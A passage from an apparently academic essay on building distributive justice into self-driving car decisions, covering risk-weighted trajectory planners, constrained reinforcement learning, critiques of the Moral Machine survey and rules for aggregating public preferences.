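Principles of distributive justice fit an objective better, because they concern how gains and losses fall on different people. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a formula that runs from the utilitarian average to the Rawlsian concern for the worst-off:

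L = (1/t) × log[(e^(t·ℓ₁) + e^(t·ℓ₂) + … + e^(t·ℓₙ)) / n]

Here ℓᵢ is person i's loss, and the designer chooses the option with the lowest L. L is close to the average loss when t is near zero and approaches the largest loss as t grows.

Rigobon wrote the formula for predictive models, where a person's loss is the model's error about that person, but it also works for crashes. In the case that made Leben's algorithm look so bad, action A gave one person a 10% chance of survival and four others 95%, while action B gave all five 11%. If each person's loss is their chance of dying, L takes these values:

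| t | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.22 | 0.89 | A |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 | A |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.89 | A |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.89 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | B |

The choice changes only when t passes about 161, so a designer can give the worst-off substantial extra weight without sacrificing four people for one percentage point. Rigobon interprets t as the degree of risk aversion of someone behind the veil of ignorance, so the designer has to decide how cautious that imaginary person is. The two aims don't always conflict, since more complex models sometimes improved both the total and the worst outcome in Rigobon's tests on real data sets.

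However, the formula contains no rights. Rawls ranked equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity above the principle about the least advantaged. Rigobon assumes that society has already secured both, but concedes that systemic inequalities suggest otherwise. If a designer tried to fix this by counting the violation of a liberty as one more loss, other people's gains could offset that violation.

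### A planner that distributes risk

Work on building justice into a system's objective has gone furthest in trajectory planning, the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses its path for the next few seconds. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present a planner that accounts for how each possible path distributes risk. It does this in emergencies and in ordinary driving, such as when choosing how much room to leave a cyclist. They set its weights by hand instead of learning them from a survey.

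The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates a risk for every road user on each of them:

R = p × H

The probability of a collision, p, comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm, H, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

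In these formulas, m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, α is the collision angle, and c_area depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from US crash records, separately for vehicle occupants and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 80-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 47.5 km/h and the car's by 2.5 km/h. The formula therefore assigns nearly all the harm to the pedestrian.

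The harm model does not use age, gender or quality of life, but it does use mass, which could act as a proxy. A 30-kilogram child in the same collision would undergo a change in velocity of 49 km/h, so a planner that estimated each pedestrian's mass would protect children slightly more than adults. Using one standard mass for all pedestrians would prevent this but make the harm estimates less accurate.

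A cost function then combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users, which a utilitarian would minimise.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to moderate its influence.
- J_R is a discount for responsibility. It adds up each person's risk multiplied by r, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that is higher for people who cause the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules.

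Under normal conditions, the planner adds costs for slow progress and discomfort, then picks the cheapest path.

The equality term has a serious defect, because it can make the planner raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose two road users face risks of 0.02 and 0.10 on one path and 0.10 each on another, and the worst possible harm is the same on both. The average risk is 0.06 on the first path and 0.10 on the second, and the differences are 0.08 and 0. With equal weights, these two terms add up to 0.14 and 0.10, so the planner chooses the second path. Nobody could justify that choice to the person whose risk is five times higher as a result.

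A small slip in the formula for the responsibility term, J_R, can change what a car does. J_B divides the total risk by the number of road users, but J_R as printed does not. With four road users and r = 0.5 for a jaywalker, the discount would be twice the jaywalker's contribution to the average, so these two terms together would reward the car for endangering the jaywalker. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, and dividing both terms by the same number would do so.

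The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. This limit resembles a right not to bear more than a certain risk, but it applies only when at least one path meets it. Otherwise, the planner chooses by J_risk alone. The limit therefore protects people in ordinary traffic but not in a dilemma, when they would need it most.

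In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risks to the car were similar. But in the simulated crashes, the two planners caused pedestrians and cyclists about the same total harm. There were few crashes, so this is weak evidence against the ethical planner, but its benefit appears mainly in its own risk estimates. The tests left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

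More recent planners build on this work. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report the objection that some of the earlier planner's principles can conflict directly, as equality and average risk do in the example above. They themselves object that the planner accounts for how well the car can predict others but not for how well others can predict the car. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may have enough information to predict that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver does not. They add that the planner doesn't account for a collision harming one side more than the other, but this seems mistaken, since its harm formula gives the two sides different values.

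Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that minimises the average of two costs, the risk from the car's perspective and the risk from everyone else's. In 683 simulated scenarios, compared with a selfish planner, it raised the car's risk cost by 7% to 9% and lowered each other road user's by 8% to 22%. A purely altruistic planner had the worst overall result, because it put so much risk on the car. The simulated road users again did not react, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about the car. The results still give good reason to think that passengers could make others much safer while taking on little extra risk themselves. But minimising an average does not limit the risk that any one person may have to bear.

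### Restricting what the car may do

A hard constraint provides such a limit. The car first removes the forbidden actions and only then consults the learned function:

choose the action a in L with the highest u(a), where L is the set of permitted actions

The car cannot take a forbidden action, however strongly the public prefers it. A strict priority order extends this idea to several rules. The car compares its options by the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risk in that order. Such an order lets a tiny gain for a road user at the top outweigh any loss to those below. Ranking rules is easier to defend than ranking people, but it has the same mathematical weakness.

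Uncertainty causes another problem, because almost every movement of a car has a small chance of killing someone. If L contained only actions with no such chance, the car could not drive anywhere. The designer therefore has to permit actions whose probability of violating the right is below some limit, and someone has to choose that limit.

Evans and colleagues show what can happen when L is empty. Their system chooses between actions when the car predicts that every one of them ends in a collision. It estimates each person's expected harm from the change in speed, the person's vulnerability and the probability of each outcome. In the version they call contractarian, which adapts a 2020 proposal by de Moura and others, the car must satisfy three conditions:

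- it keeps to the traffic code even in a dilemma;
- it does not endanger people who had no part in creating the dilemma, so it never uses the pavement;
- it minimises the largest expected harm, provided that everyone else's stays below a danger threshold.

The ban on driving onto the pavement protects the lone bystander whom a car might otherwise hit to save five people in the road. The ban is closer to the German court's judgment on hijacked aircraft than Leben's algorithm is. The threshold is harder to apply because setting it requires detailed crash data, most of which is privately held.

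When no action keeps everyone's expected harm below the threshold, the car gives priority to the people with the highest "ethical valence", a weight that reflects how strong a claim to safety society thinks they have. This weight can depend on criteria such as age group and gender. Evans and colleagues want valences to reflect factors such as vulnerability and liability, and insist that they should not measure popularity. But a German manufacturer that used age as a criterion would break the law in the very cases the statute covers. A designer who wants the constraint to protect equal treatment has to ensure that the fallback rule protects it too.

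Constraints are also harder to impose on a system that learns by trial and error. Li and Okhrin trained a driving agent called EthicAR on 1,300 real traffic scenarios. They reused three of Geisslinger and colleagues' four principles, leaving out responsibility, and turned their combined cost D into a constraint:

maximise J(π), provided that D(π) ≤ η

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), J is its reward for driving well, and η is the limit on the cost D. During training, the software enforces the limit with a penalty. It subtracts λ × (D − η) from the reward and raises λ as long as the agent exceeds the limit.

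The researchers tested the agent on 75 scenarios it had not seen and compared it with versions that lacked some of its parts. Where the table lists a limit, it is 0.6.

| Version | Average risk to others | Average risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Constraint, but no memory of earlier moments | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Constraint, but no extra practice on rare dangers | 0.165 | 0.049 |
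| Full EthicAR | 0.071 | 0.029 |

EthicAR put others at less than half the risk that the agent with a fixed penalty did. In one scenario, it stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the other agents tried to overtake. But both incomplete versions with a constraint did slightly worse than the agent with a fixed penalty, so the constraint alone does not explain EthicAR's success. Dangerous moments are so rare in the data that an agent hardly learns what the constraint requires without extra practice on them.

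Even full compliance would not mean that a right is respected, because D is an average over many drives. If 99 drives each cost 0.1 and one costs 50, the average is 0.599, which satisfies a limit of 0.6. The other 99 drives do not help the person endangered on the last one, so the limit would have to apply to every drive to protect each person.

### Changing what the model learns from

The remaining place to intervene is the training data. A designer can remove some of people's choices, replace them or ask different people. For instance, the designer could replace answers to dilemmas about age with coin tosses to teach the model that age does not matter. If coin tosses replace a share q of the answers to a dilemma, the proportion that favours an option changes from P to

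(1 − q) × P + q × 0.5

Suppose a single respondent has the averaged weights from the three-voter example. The gap between one child and one old person is 1.7, so the model predicts that this respondent saves the child about 96% of the time. If coin tosses replace a quarter of the answers, the figure falls to 84%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.0 and an s of about 0.59. If both age weights shrink by this factor, the car still saves one child rather than two old people. Replacing half of the answers lowers s to about 0.36 and reverses the choice. The preference disappears only when all of the answers are replaced, and the designer could also remove it by deleting the feature.

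People's answers may also fail to teach the principle that a designer wants. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tested this in *The Ethical Decision Head*, published in August 2026, using a component that takes over when braking cannot prevent a crash and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios and a codebook that specified the correct action under each of two theories. The utilitarian answer was always the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties, and the "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course.

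Two students without training in ethics then compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A reward model learned from their answers, using the same kind of choice formula as the Moral Machine models. The system's total reward was:

R = 0.3 × (basic safety) + 0.7 × (learned preference) + λ × (explicit ethical rule)

λ is 0 by default, so the explicit rule has no effect. When a designer sets λ to 1, the Kantian rule subtracts 100 points for any swerve that hits a pedestrian. The learned preference can contribute only about 2 points either way, so the penalty works almost like a hard constraint.

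The utilitarian version chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of test scenarios after training with human feedback, compared with a peak of 90.3% without it. In about half of the scenarios, the feedback-trained system sacrificed the car's occupants instead of minimising casualties. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded heroism and disliked actively redirecting harm, and that the system faithfully learned ethics as people practise it.

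That conclusion is too strong. Two raters cannot represent people in general, as the researchers acknowledge. The trained system swerved right but never left, although swerving left was correct in half of the scenarios. A dislike of redirecting harm would discourage swerving equally in both directions, so the pattern looks more like a training failure. The researchers' own analysis also found that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the answers. The experiment does show that a designer who wants a particular principle cannot assume that human feedback will produce it.

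The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time, but this only confirmed that the training software worked, because a program that ignored the scenario would have done the same. The rule is also a poor version of Kant. It assigns no penalty to staying on course, however many people the car kills, and it treats a pedestrian hit by a swerving car as a means, although the car does not need that pedestrian for anything. Geisslinger and four co-authors pointed out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021) that a trajectory planner, unlike a trolley on its track, has no initial setting. It calculates every path, including the one straight ahead, so staying on course is also a choice that its designers have to justify.

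### What resists encoding

Engineers could partly write some legal tests, such as proportionality, as formulas. A car with a list of possible paths can apply its necessity test by checking whether a less intrusive path would serve equally well. This check would have ruled out the path that multiplied one person's risk by five for nobody's benefit. But the car can do the final balancing step only if someone has already put numbers on both sides, and choosing those numbers is most of the court's work.

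Exceptions are difficult because nobody can list them all beforehand. The responsibility term assigns part of the blame to a pedestrian who runs into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that this pedestrian might be careless or fleeing from an attacker, and that the car's sensors may not reveal which. A court could learn the difference at a hearing months later, but the planner has to apply one value of r to both people, so a value that is fair to the careless pedestrian is unfair to the one fleeing.

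The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair argues that a law for self-driving cars would have to contain numbers if code is to follow it. He and Norbert Paulo write in a 2025 book that "Regulation needs to talk to code". Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, agrees but complains that the book only hints at how to do this. Poszler's dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), shows the scale of the task. It proposes a decision model for self-driving cars and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

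Legislators already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable when they set speed limits and blood alcohol limits. A rule for dilemmas would require numbers that are more uncomfortable to set. Parliament might have to state, for example, that a car may swerve to save five people only if the swerve has less than a 5% chance of killing a bystander. If the law gives no number, as in Germany, the manufacturer's engineers have to choose one, and the public may never learn what it is.

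Hölzer suggests that cars brake by default in a crash instead of making evasive manoeuvres. Lawmakers could write this rule without ranking victims or assigning a value to a life, and engineers could implement it with today's technology. But the car would sometimes kill five people when it could have swerved and killed one. That may be acceptable if cars can rarely predict the result of swerving, but the case for the rule weakens as their predictions improve.

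Giving reasons is only partly a technical problem. A planner with separate cost terms can record how much each contributed to its choice, which a neural network trained on survey answers usually cannot. An injured pedestrian could learn from such a record how the car reached its decision, but not why the weights were fair. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging each path by the reasons of the people it affects, including cyclists, pedestrians and policymakers. Designers would still have to supply those reasons before the car met any of these people. Evans and colleagues call dignity "not computable" and conclude that a car makes no moral decisions, and that its designers and manufacturers have to answer for what it does.

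An appeal requires someone who can listen to an objection and change the decision. A car in an emergency cannot wait for an appeal, so people have to challenge its weights and limits before a regulator approves the car, or go to court after a crash to have them changed. Both are possible only if the manufacturer discloses the weights and limits and a public body has the power to overrule them.

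## Whether averaged survey answers are a public verdict

Suppose a regulator asks a carmaker to justify the weights in its cars, and the carmaker replies that the public chose them. That is true only if the survey answers show what people think a car should do and the averaging combines those answers in a way respondents have reason to accept. Critics of the Moral Machine dispute both points.

### The option the survey left out

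The Moral Machine had no option to treat both groups equally, so someone who thought a car should ignore people's sex still had to choose whether it killed the man or the woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this design produced some of the preferences it seemed to reveal.

In one survey, 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom said how they would program self-driving cars. About half had to choose between two policies, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse, and 96.1% of them spared the children. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally. Of these, 77.3% chose equal treatment and 22.2% spared the children. The two groups differed even more on sex. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose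 it.

The new option was the only one that did not mention killing, so some people may have chosen it because they thought nobody would die. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the survey with 843 Americans and a reworded third option, under which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for treating young and old equally fell to 61.1%, while 38.8% would spare the young. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, and the other also considered who those people were. Nearly 90% chose the first car.

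Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing, for example by always sparing whoever was crossing legally. They argued that if millions of people had done this, the survey would have found no preference about age.

Awad and colleagues also published new data from a page that visitors could open after the 13 dilemmas, which had nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who thought age should not count could put it in the middle. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave final positions for 585,531 users. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians against passengers, all of which had mattered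 little in the dilemmas, but not for age or the other strong preferences, which were for humans, more lives and people crossing legally.

Social status was the exception, because visitors had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues think the dilemma answers may reflect an implicit bias that the same people would be unhappy to see a car act on. This is a large concession, because a function fitted to those answers would contain that bias.

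The slider is weaker evidence of users' views on age than one would expect from the number of users. The website started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices the user had just made, rather than in the middle. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Moving the slider to equality would have contradicted the choices of someone who had just sacrificed several old people. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among users who had moved the age slider, but those users also started from the website's estimate and may have adjusted it too little.

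Visitors could have ignored age, but the average doesn't show how many did. The Moral Machine found an average effect of 0.49 for youth. That would result if every visitor leaned moderately towards the young, or if 49% always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age. In the second case, most of the public would agree with German law. A carmaker that fits a single weight for age to everyone's answers could not tell the two cases apart. If the 38.8% in Bigman and Gray's second study always spared the young and everyone else ignored age, the effect would be about 0.39, so the two surveys conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures.

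### What people mean by equality

A car told to ignore age still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit. People who chose equal treatment may have wanted the car to stay on course, choose at random, or save the larger group regardless of who was in it. Choosing at random would often kill the larger group, though almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted to save fewer people.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced the vague option with definite rules. Their 102 participants considered three pairs of people: a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. For each pair, they could save one, save the other, or follow a rule that applied regardless of who the people were. The rule was inaction, random choice, or alternation between the two kinds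 of victim, and each pair appeared once with each rule. Participants chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation.

The table shows how many people wanted the car to ignore each feature. The figures from 2020 come from the reworded survey.

| Feature | Ignore it (2020) | Ignore it (2025) | German and EU vehicle rules |
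|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 93% | 90% | Weighting forbidden |
| Fitness | 89% | Not tested | Weighting forbidden |
| Social status | 85% | 74% | Weighting forbidden |
| Age | 61% | 41% | Weighting forbidden |
| Number of lives | 18% | Not tested | No express rule |

Public opinion comes much closer to the law when surveys let people say that a feature should not count. Large majorities then agree with the German and EU rules on sex, fitness and status. People don't choose equality on every question, since 82% in the reworded survey still wanted cars to save more lives.

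Whether age should count remains unsettled. Support for ignoring it was 77% in one survey, 61% after a change of wording, and 41% when the alternative was a definite rule. The last figure comes from a small sample, and Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman warn that differences in wording make it hard to compare with the others. But a preference that can switch between minority and majority with the wording is a poor basis for overruling a statute in either direction.

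Forced choices can reveal a bias that people would not want cars to act on. Bigman and Gray make this point in reply to the objection that people choose equality because it sounds respectable, and that forced choices show what they really think. Awad and colleagues mention this kind of social pressure as a limitation of Bigman and Gray's method. In Bigman and Gray's thought experiment, the Moral Machine makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but it would not follow that people want to share the road with racist cars. The thought experiment is convincing because a carmaker installs a general rule, and a bias that people would reject as a rule gives the carmaker no mandate, even if it is useful information for a psychologist.

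### Answers without opinions behind them

An equality option helps only people who already have an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question several months apart. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, because the respondent has no opinion and answers out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different preference.

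*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in the kind of ratings developers use to train language models. It searched two existing data sets, in which people had scored chatbot replies or judged how harmful a user's request was, for cases where the same person had rated the same item twice, or two items with the same meaning.

In the first data set, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts cover only the inconsistent answers, and the researchers had to judge whether an exchange gave anyone a reason to have an opinion.

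The second data set is better evidence of how common the problem is. It included 281 cases in which one person rated two harmful requests that had the same meaning but different wording. The scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a paraphrase of it.

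How much this matters for an average depends on the kind of error. If some respondents guess at random, their answers pull the result towards an even split but do not reverse it. A strong preference, like the one for saving more lives, would still show if many respondents guessed. The Moral Machine's weak preference for staying on course, an effect of 0.06, is harder to interpret. It could mean that most people care slightly about it, or that a few care and the rest have no opinion.

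Wording is more dangerous because, like a shared prejudice, it can push many people's answers in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that errors in the harm ratings were also lopsided. The less consistent raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who gives nearly everything a very high score has little room to be inconsistent. Nor were the consistent raters necessarily right. But a developer still has to decide whether to keep the inconsistent answers, and that decision changes the majority's judgement on many requests.

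These ratings concern chatbots, and people may have firmer views about killing children than about greetings. But the answers about age changed, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

### What separate comparisons cannot show

People can also have firm convictions that do not fit the question. Flanigan and Si reanalysed interviews in which 20 people each compared three pairs of patients who needed a kidney. In 18 of the interviews, they found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live ten more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live twenty. The participant answered, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

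Flanigan and Si tested how forced answers affect a learned function by simulating people with known weights on five features. When a simulated person was torn or indifferent, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like them. On average, the functions learned from these answers chose nearly as well as the true weights, losing 0.5% to 2.6% of the utility at stake, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39%. A function that is accurate on average can therefore still be badly wrong about particular decisions.

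When simulated respondents could report indecision, and were moderately indecisive, about 25 questions gave more accurate weights than 100 forced choices did. Results from real people might be less accurate, because some would say they couldn't decide just to save effort.

An example from Flanigan and Si shows how case-by-case answers can also hide a concern about a pattern of decisions. In it, someone has to say how to distribute two food parcels between Ann and Ben. This person cares most that each of them gets one, but also slightly wants to favour Ann because she is a relative.

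One survey question covers only the first parcel. The person's concern for equality can't settle it, because the parcel should go to whoever won't get the second, and that is unknown. The person therefore picks Ann because of the slight family preference, and does the same for the second parcel. The fitted function matches both answers perfectly and gives Ann both parcels, which is close to the worst result by the person's own standards.

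Someone who wants cars to spread danger evenly across a city's neighbourhoods also cannot express that concern by answering a question about a single crash. They could if the survey showed them two complete policies and the deaths each would cause over a year.

### How often a minority gets its way

People would still disagree even if the survey were perfect. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what happens to a minority when a designer averages everyone's weights, as the voting-based system of 2017 does.

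Their model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights. Everyone's weights also have the same overall size, so no one counts for more by answering more consistently. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. The groups agree about everything if the angle between their arrows is 0 degrees and disagree about everything if it is 180 degrees. They generate cases at random, with every type of trade-off equally likely, and calculate how often the average sides with the minority when the groups disagree.

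Suppose 70% of people care only about the risk to pedestrians and 30% care only about the risk to passengers, so the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart. The averaged function gives pedestrians a weight of 0.7 and passengers 0.3. In a disputed case, where one option is better for pedestrians and the other is better for passengers, the minority wins only if the difference for passengers is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times as large as the difference for pedestrians. That happens in about 26% of disputed cases, which is less than the minority's 30% share of the population.

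The general formula in this model is:

minority's share of disputed cases = (angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the two groups)

In the example, the averaged arrow lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's, and 23.2 / 90 is about 0.26. The table applies the formula to a 30% minority at other angles.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
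|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

When the groups almost agree, the minority wins nearly its full share of disputes, but there are few of them. At 150 degrees the groups want largely opposite things, so most of the minority's weight cancels some of the majority's without changing which option wins. The minority then loses about 87% of disputes, and disputes are far more common.

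The numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Real groups are not uniform, and real crashes do not involve every trade-off equally often. Feffer and colleagues made the groups uniform to keep the analysis clear, but they argue that the problem does not disappear when opinions vary within a group.

"Tyranny" is still too strong a word for this result. If the two groups voted case by case, the minority would lose every time. Averaging lets it win the cases that matter most to it, which is a sensible way to divide them. A carmaker could fairly say that its function gives minorities more influence than a referendum on each crash would, but not that it gives every group a proportionate say.

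### When people answer strategically

The result is much worse for the minority if people try to influence the outcome. In the same example, the minority reports its true weights, 0 for pedestrians and 1 for passengers. The majority could report a weight of 0.90 for pedestrians and −0.43 for passengers, as if it wanted passengers to come to harm. The averages are then:

pedestrians: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63

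passengers: 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 = 0

The function no longer includes passengers, and the majority wins every disputed case. This outcome is stable because neither group can gain by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the game has such an outcome. If the groups are almost completely opposed, there may be no stable outcome, and each group keeps having a reason to change its answers. For a 30% minority, this instability begins once the angle between the groups reaches about 155 degrees.

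Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the majority does not need to conspire, since each member who understands the situation has the same reason to exaggerate. Such exaggeration seems unlikely in a survey of 1.3 million people, because one person's answers would barely move the average and most visitors to the Moral Machine were probably curious rather than trying to influence the result. The risk would grow if people knew that the answers would control real cars. A manufacturer that wanted its cars to protect passengers, or a campaign with many followers, would then have a reason to organise exaggerated answers.

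### Medians, lotteries and taking turns

A designer could replace the average with the median, which is the middle weight when everyone's weights for a feature are sorted from lowest to highest. An extreme answer has no more effect on the median than a moderate one on the same side, so a single person gains nothing by exaggerating. But if 70% of people share a weight, that weight is the median. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the median therefore gives the minority no influence on the result, even when everyone answers honestly.

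Random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and uses that person's weights. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody has a reason to lie, because anyone's answers might become the rule. The drawback depends on how often the lottery takes place. If it takes place once for a whole fleet of cars, one stranger's convictions, including any prejudices, determine how the cars act in every crash. If each crash has its own lottery, two identical crashes can end differently only because of the draw. Economists who have studied the method doubt that it suits momentous decisions.

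Groups can also take turns. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* examines voting rules for a long series of decisions. Under these rules, if 30% of voters always agree, they should get their way about 30% of the time. Such rules give more influence to voters who have been losing.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the rule knows in advance:

- Sequential Phragmén decides each case as it arises. It guarantees that someone in the minority approves of 30% of the decisions, but this may be a different person each time, so each member may be satisfied less often.
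- The Method of Equal Shares guarantees that at least one member approves of 30% of the decisions, but it needs to know how many decisions there will be.
- Proportional Approval Voting extends this guarantee to groups that agree only some of the time, but it needs everyone's preferences about every decision before it makes the first one.

In a test with Moral Machine data, researchers trained a model for each country and had the models vote on new dilemmas. Proportional voting rules satisfied the countries more equally than a single global model did, unless the countries already had very similar preferences.

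Taking turns is a good way for a food charity to choose between recipients because a pantry that loses this week may win next week, but a person killed by a car gets no later turn. Nobody knows how many crashes there will be, which rules out the second and third methods. Worse, the outcome of a crash would depend on unrelated crashes before it. An older man could die because the voters who would have saved him had won the last dispute, and neither he nor his family could regard that as a reason.

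All these methods protect people who hold minority opinions, but those may not be the people in danger. If 30% of respondents want cars to spare executives before homeless people, a perfectly proportional rule decides 30% of disputes the way they want. Homeless people would be safer under a median, which would ignore the prejudice as long as most respondents rejected it. Whether a group deserves a share of the decisions depends on what it wants, and no rule for counting answers takes that into account.

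### The dispute over Delphi

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) makes the sharpest case against learned moral judgements. It rejects the premise of Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021. Delphi took a description of almost any situation and returned a moral judgement, such as "It's bad" or "you shouldn't". Jiang and colleagues had trained it on a large collection of people's judgements, much of it from Reddit.

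Talat and colleagues compare averaging moral judgments with the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report that the average of many guesses at a contest came very close to the true weight of an ox. Anyone could check the ox's weight, and they think it is a category error to treat morality as the same kind of question. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. A model that learned from people there could learn the prejudice as a moral truth.

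They call a moral rule derived this way "populism without democracy". It is based on what most people think but gives them no chance to take part, hear objections or change the result. Moral opinion has often improved because a minority argued with the majority, as it did over slavery, whereas a model keeps reproducing the opinions in its training data. Nobody is accountable for the model's judgements either. The crowd workers could have defended their own answers, but Delphi recombined those answers into judgements about situations the workers had never seen, and no one person holds the resulting set of views.

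Delphi's creators said that the model described how people judge everyday situations, and they did not claim to have found moral truths. They acknowledged that its judgements mainly reflected English-speaking culture in the United States, and they warned on its website against using its output as advice. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that outputs "you shouldn't" is giving its user a moral instruction, even if its creators call it descriptive.

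Talat and colleagues are right about Delphi, but the fault lies partly in how it reported its results. It gave a single verdict, which hides disagreement. If it had reported that 60% of a named group of Americans thought an action wrong and 40% did not, it would have been describing opinion. The tests of Delphi had the same weakness, because three crowd workers assessed each judgement and the majority decided whether it was acceptable. If the public is split 60 to 40 on a question, a majority of three people picked at random will side with the smaller group about 35% of the time.

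Retraining such a model on more varied data would make it a better guide to what people think, but it would not answer the charge of populism, which depends on what the model is used for. Lawmakers can read a survey, argue about it and reject it, and a reader of Delphi's website could ignore the answer. The charge applies most strongly to a model that controls a car, because a pedestrian in the car's path cannot reject the model's decision.

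### What perfect data would leave open

A better survey could fix most of the faults in measurement. It would use a representative sample, include an equality option with a definite meaning and an "undecided" option, repeat some questions in different words, and cover complete policies as well as single crashes. The studies so far suggest that it would find little support for weighing sex, fitness or status. It might also find that the public has no settled view on age, in which case a carmaker would have to report that instead of fitting a weight for age.

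Even flawless data would not settle which counting rule to use. Suppose a 30% minority's arrow is 90 degrees from the majority's. The minority would win 26% of its disputes with the majority under averaging, none under a median, and 30% under a lottery for each crash. Further answers about crashes cannot show which of these results is the public's decision. A carmaker could ask people which rule they prefer, but it would need a rule for counting those answers too.

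Parliaments avoid this regress because a constitution or standing orders set the voting rules before anyone knows which bills will come up. The 2017 averaging rule lacks that authority because its designers chose it after the visitors had answered and never asked them whether they would accept it.

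## Whether deliberation and lawmaking can make public preferences authoritative

Even if the Moral Machine's visitors had approved the rule for averaging their answers, they would have had no power over pedestrians who never visited the site. Some further process has to turn their preferences into a decision that binds other people. Scholars could test the preferences against moral theory, the public could help write the rules that an AI system follows, or a legislature could enact the preferences as law. In each case, the authority of the result depends heavily on who writes the final text and who can reject it.

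### Testing preferences against moral theory

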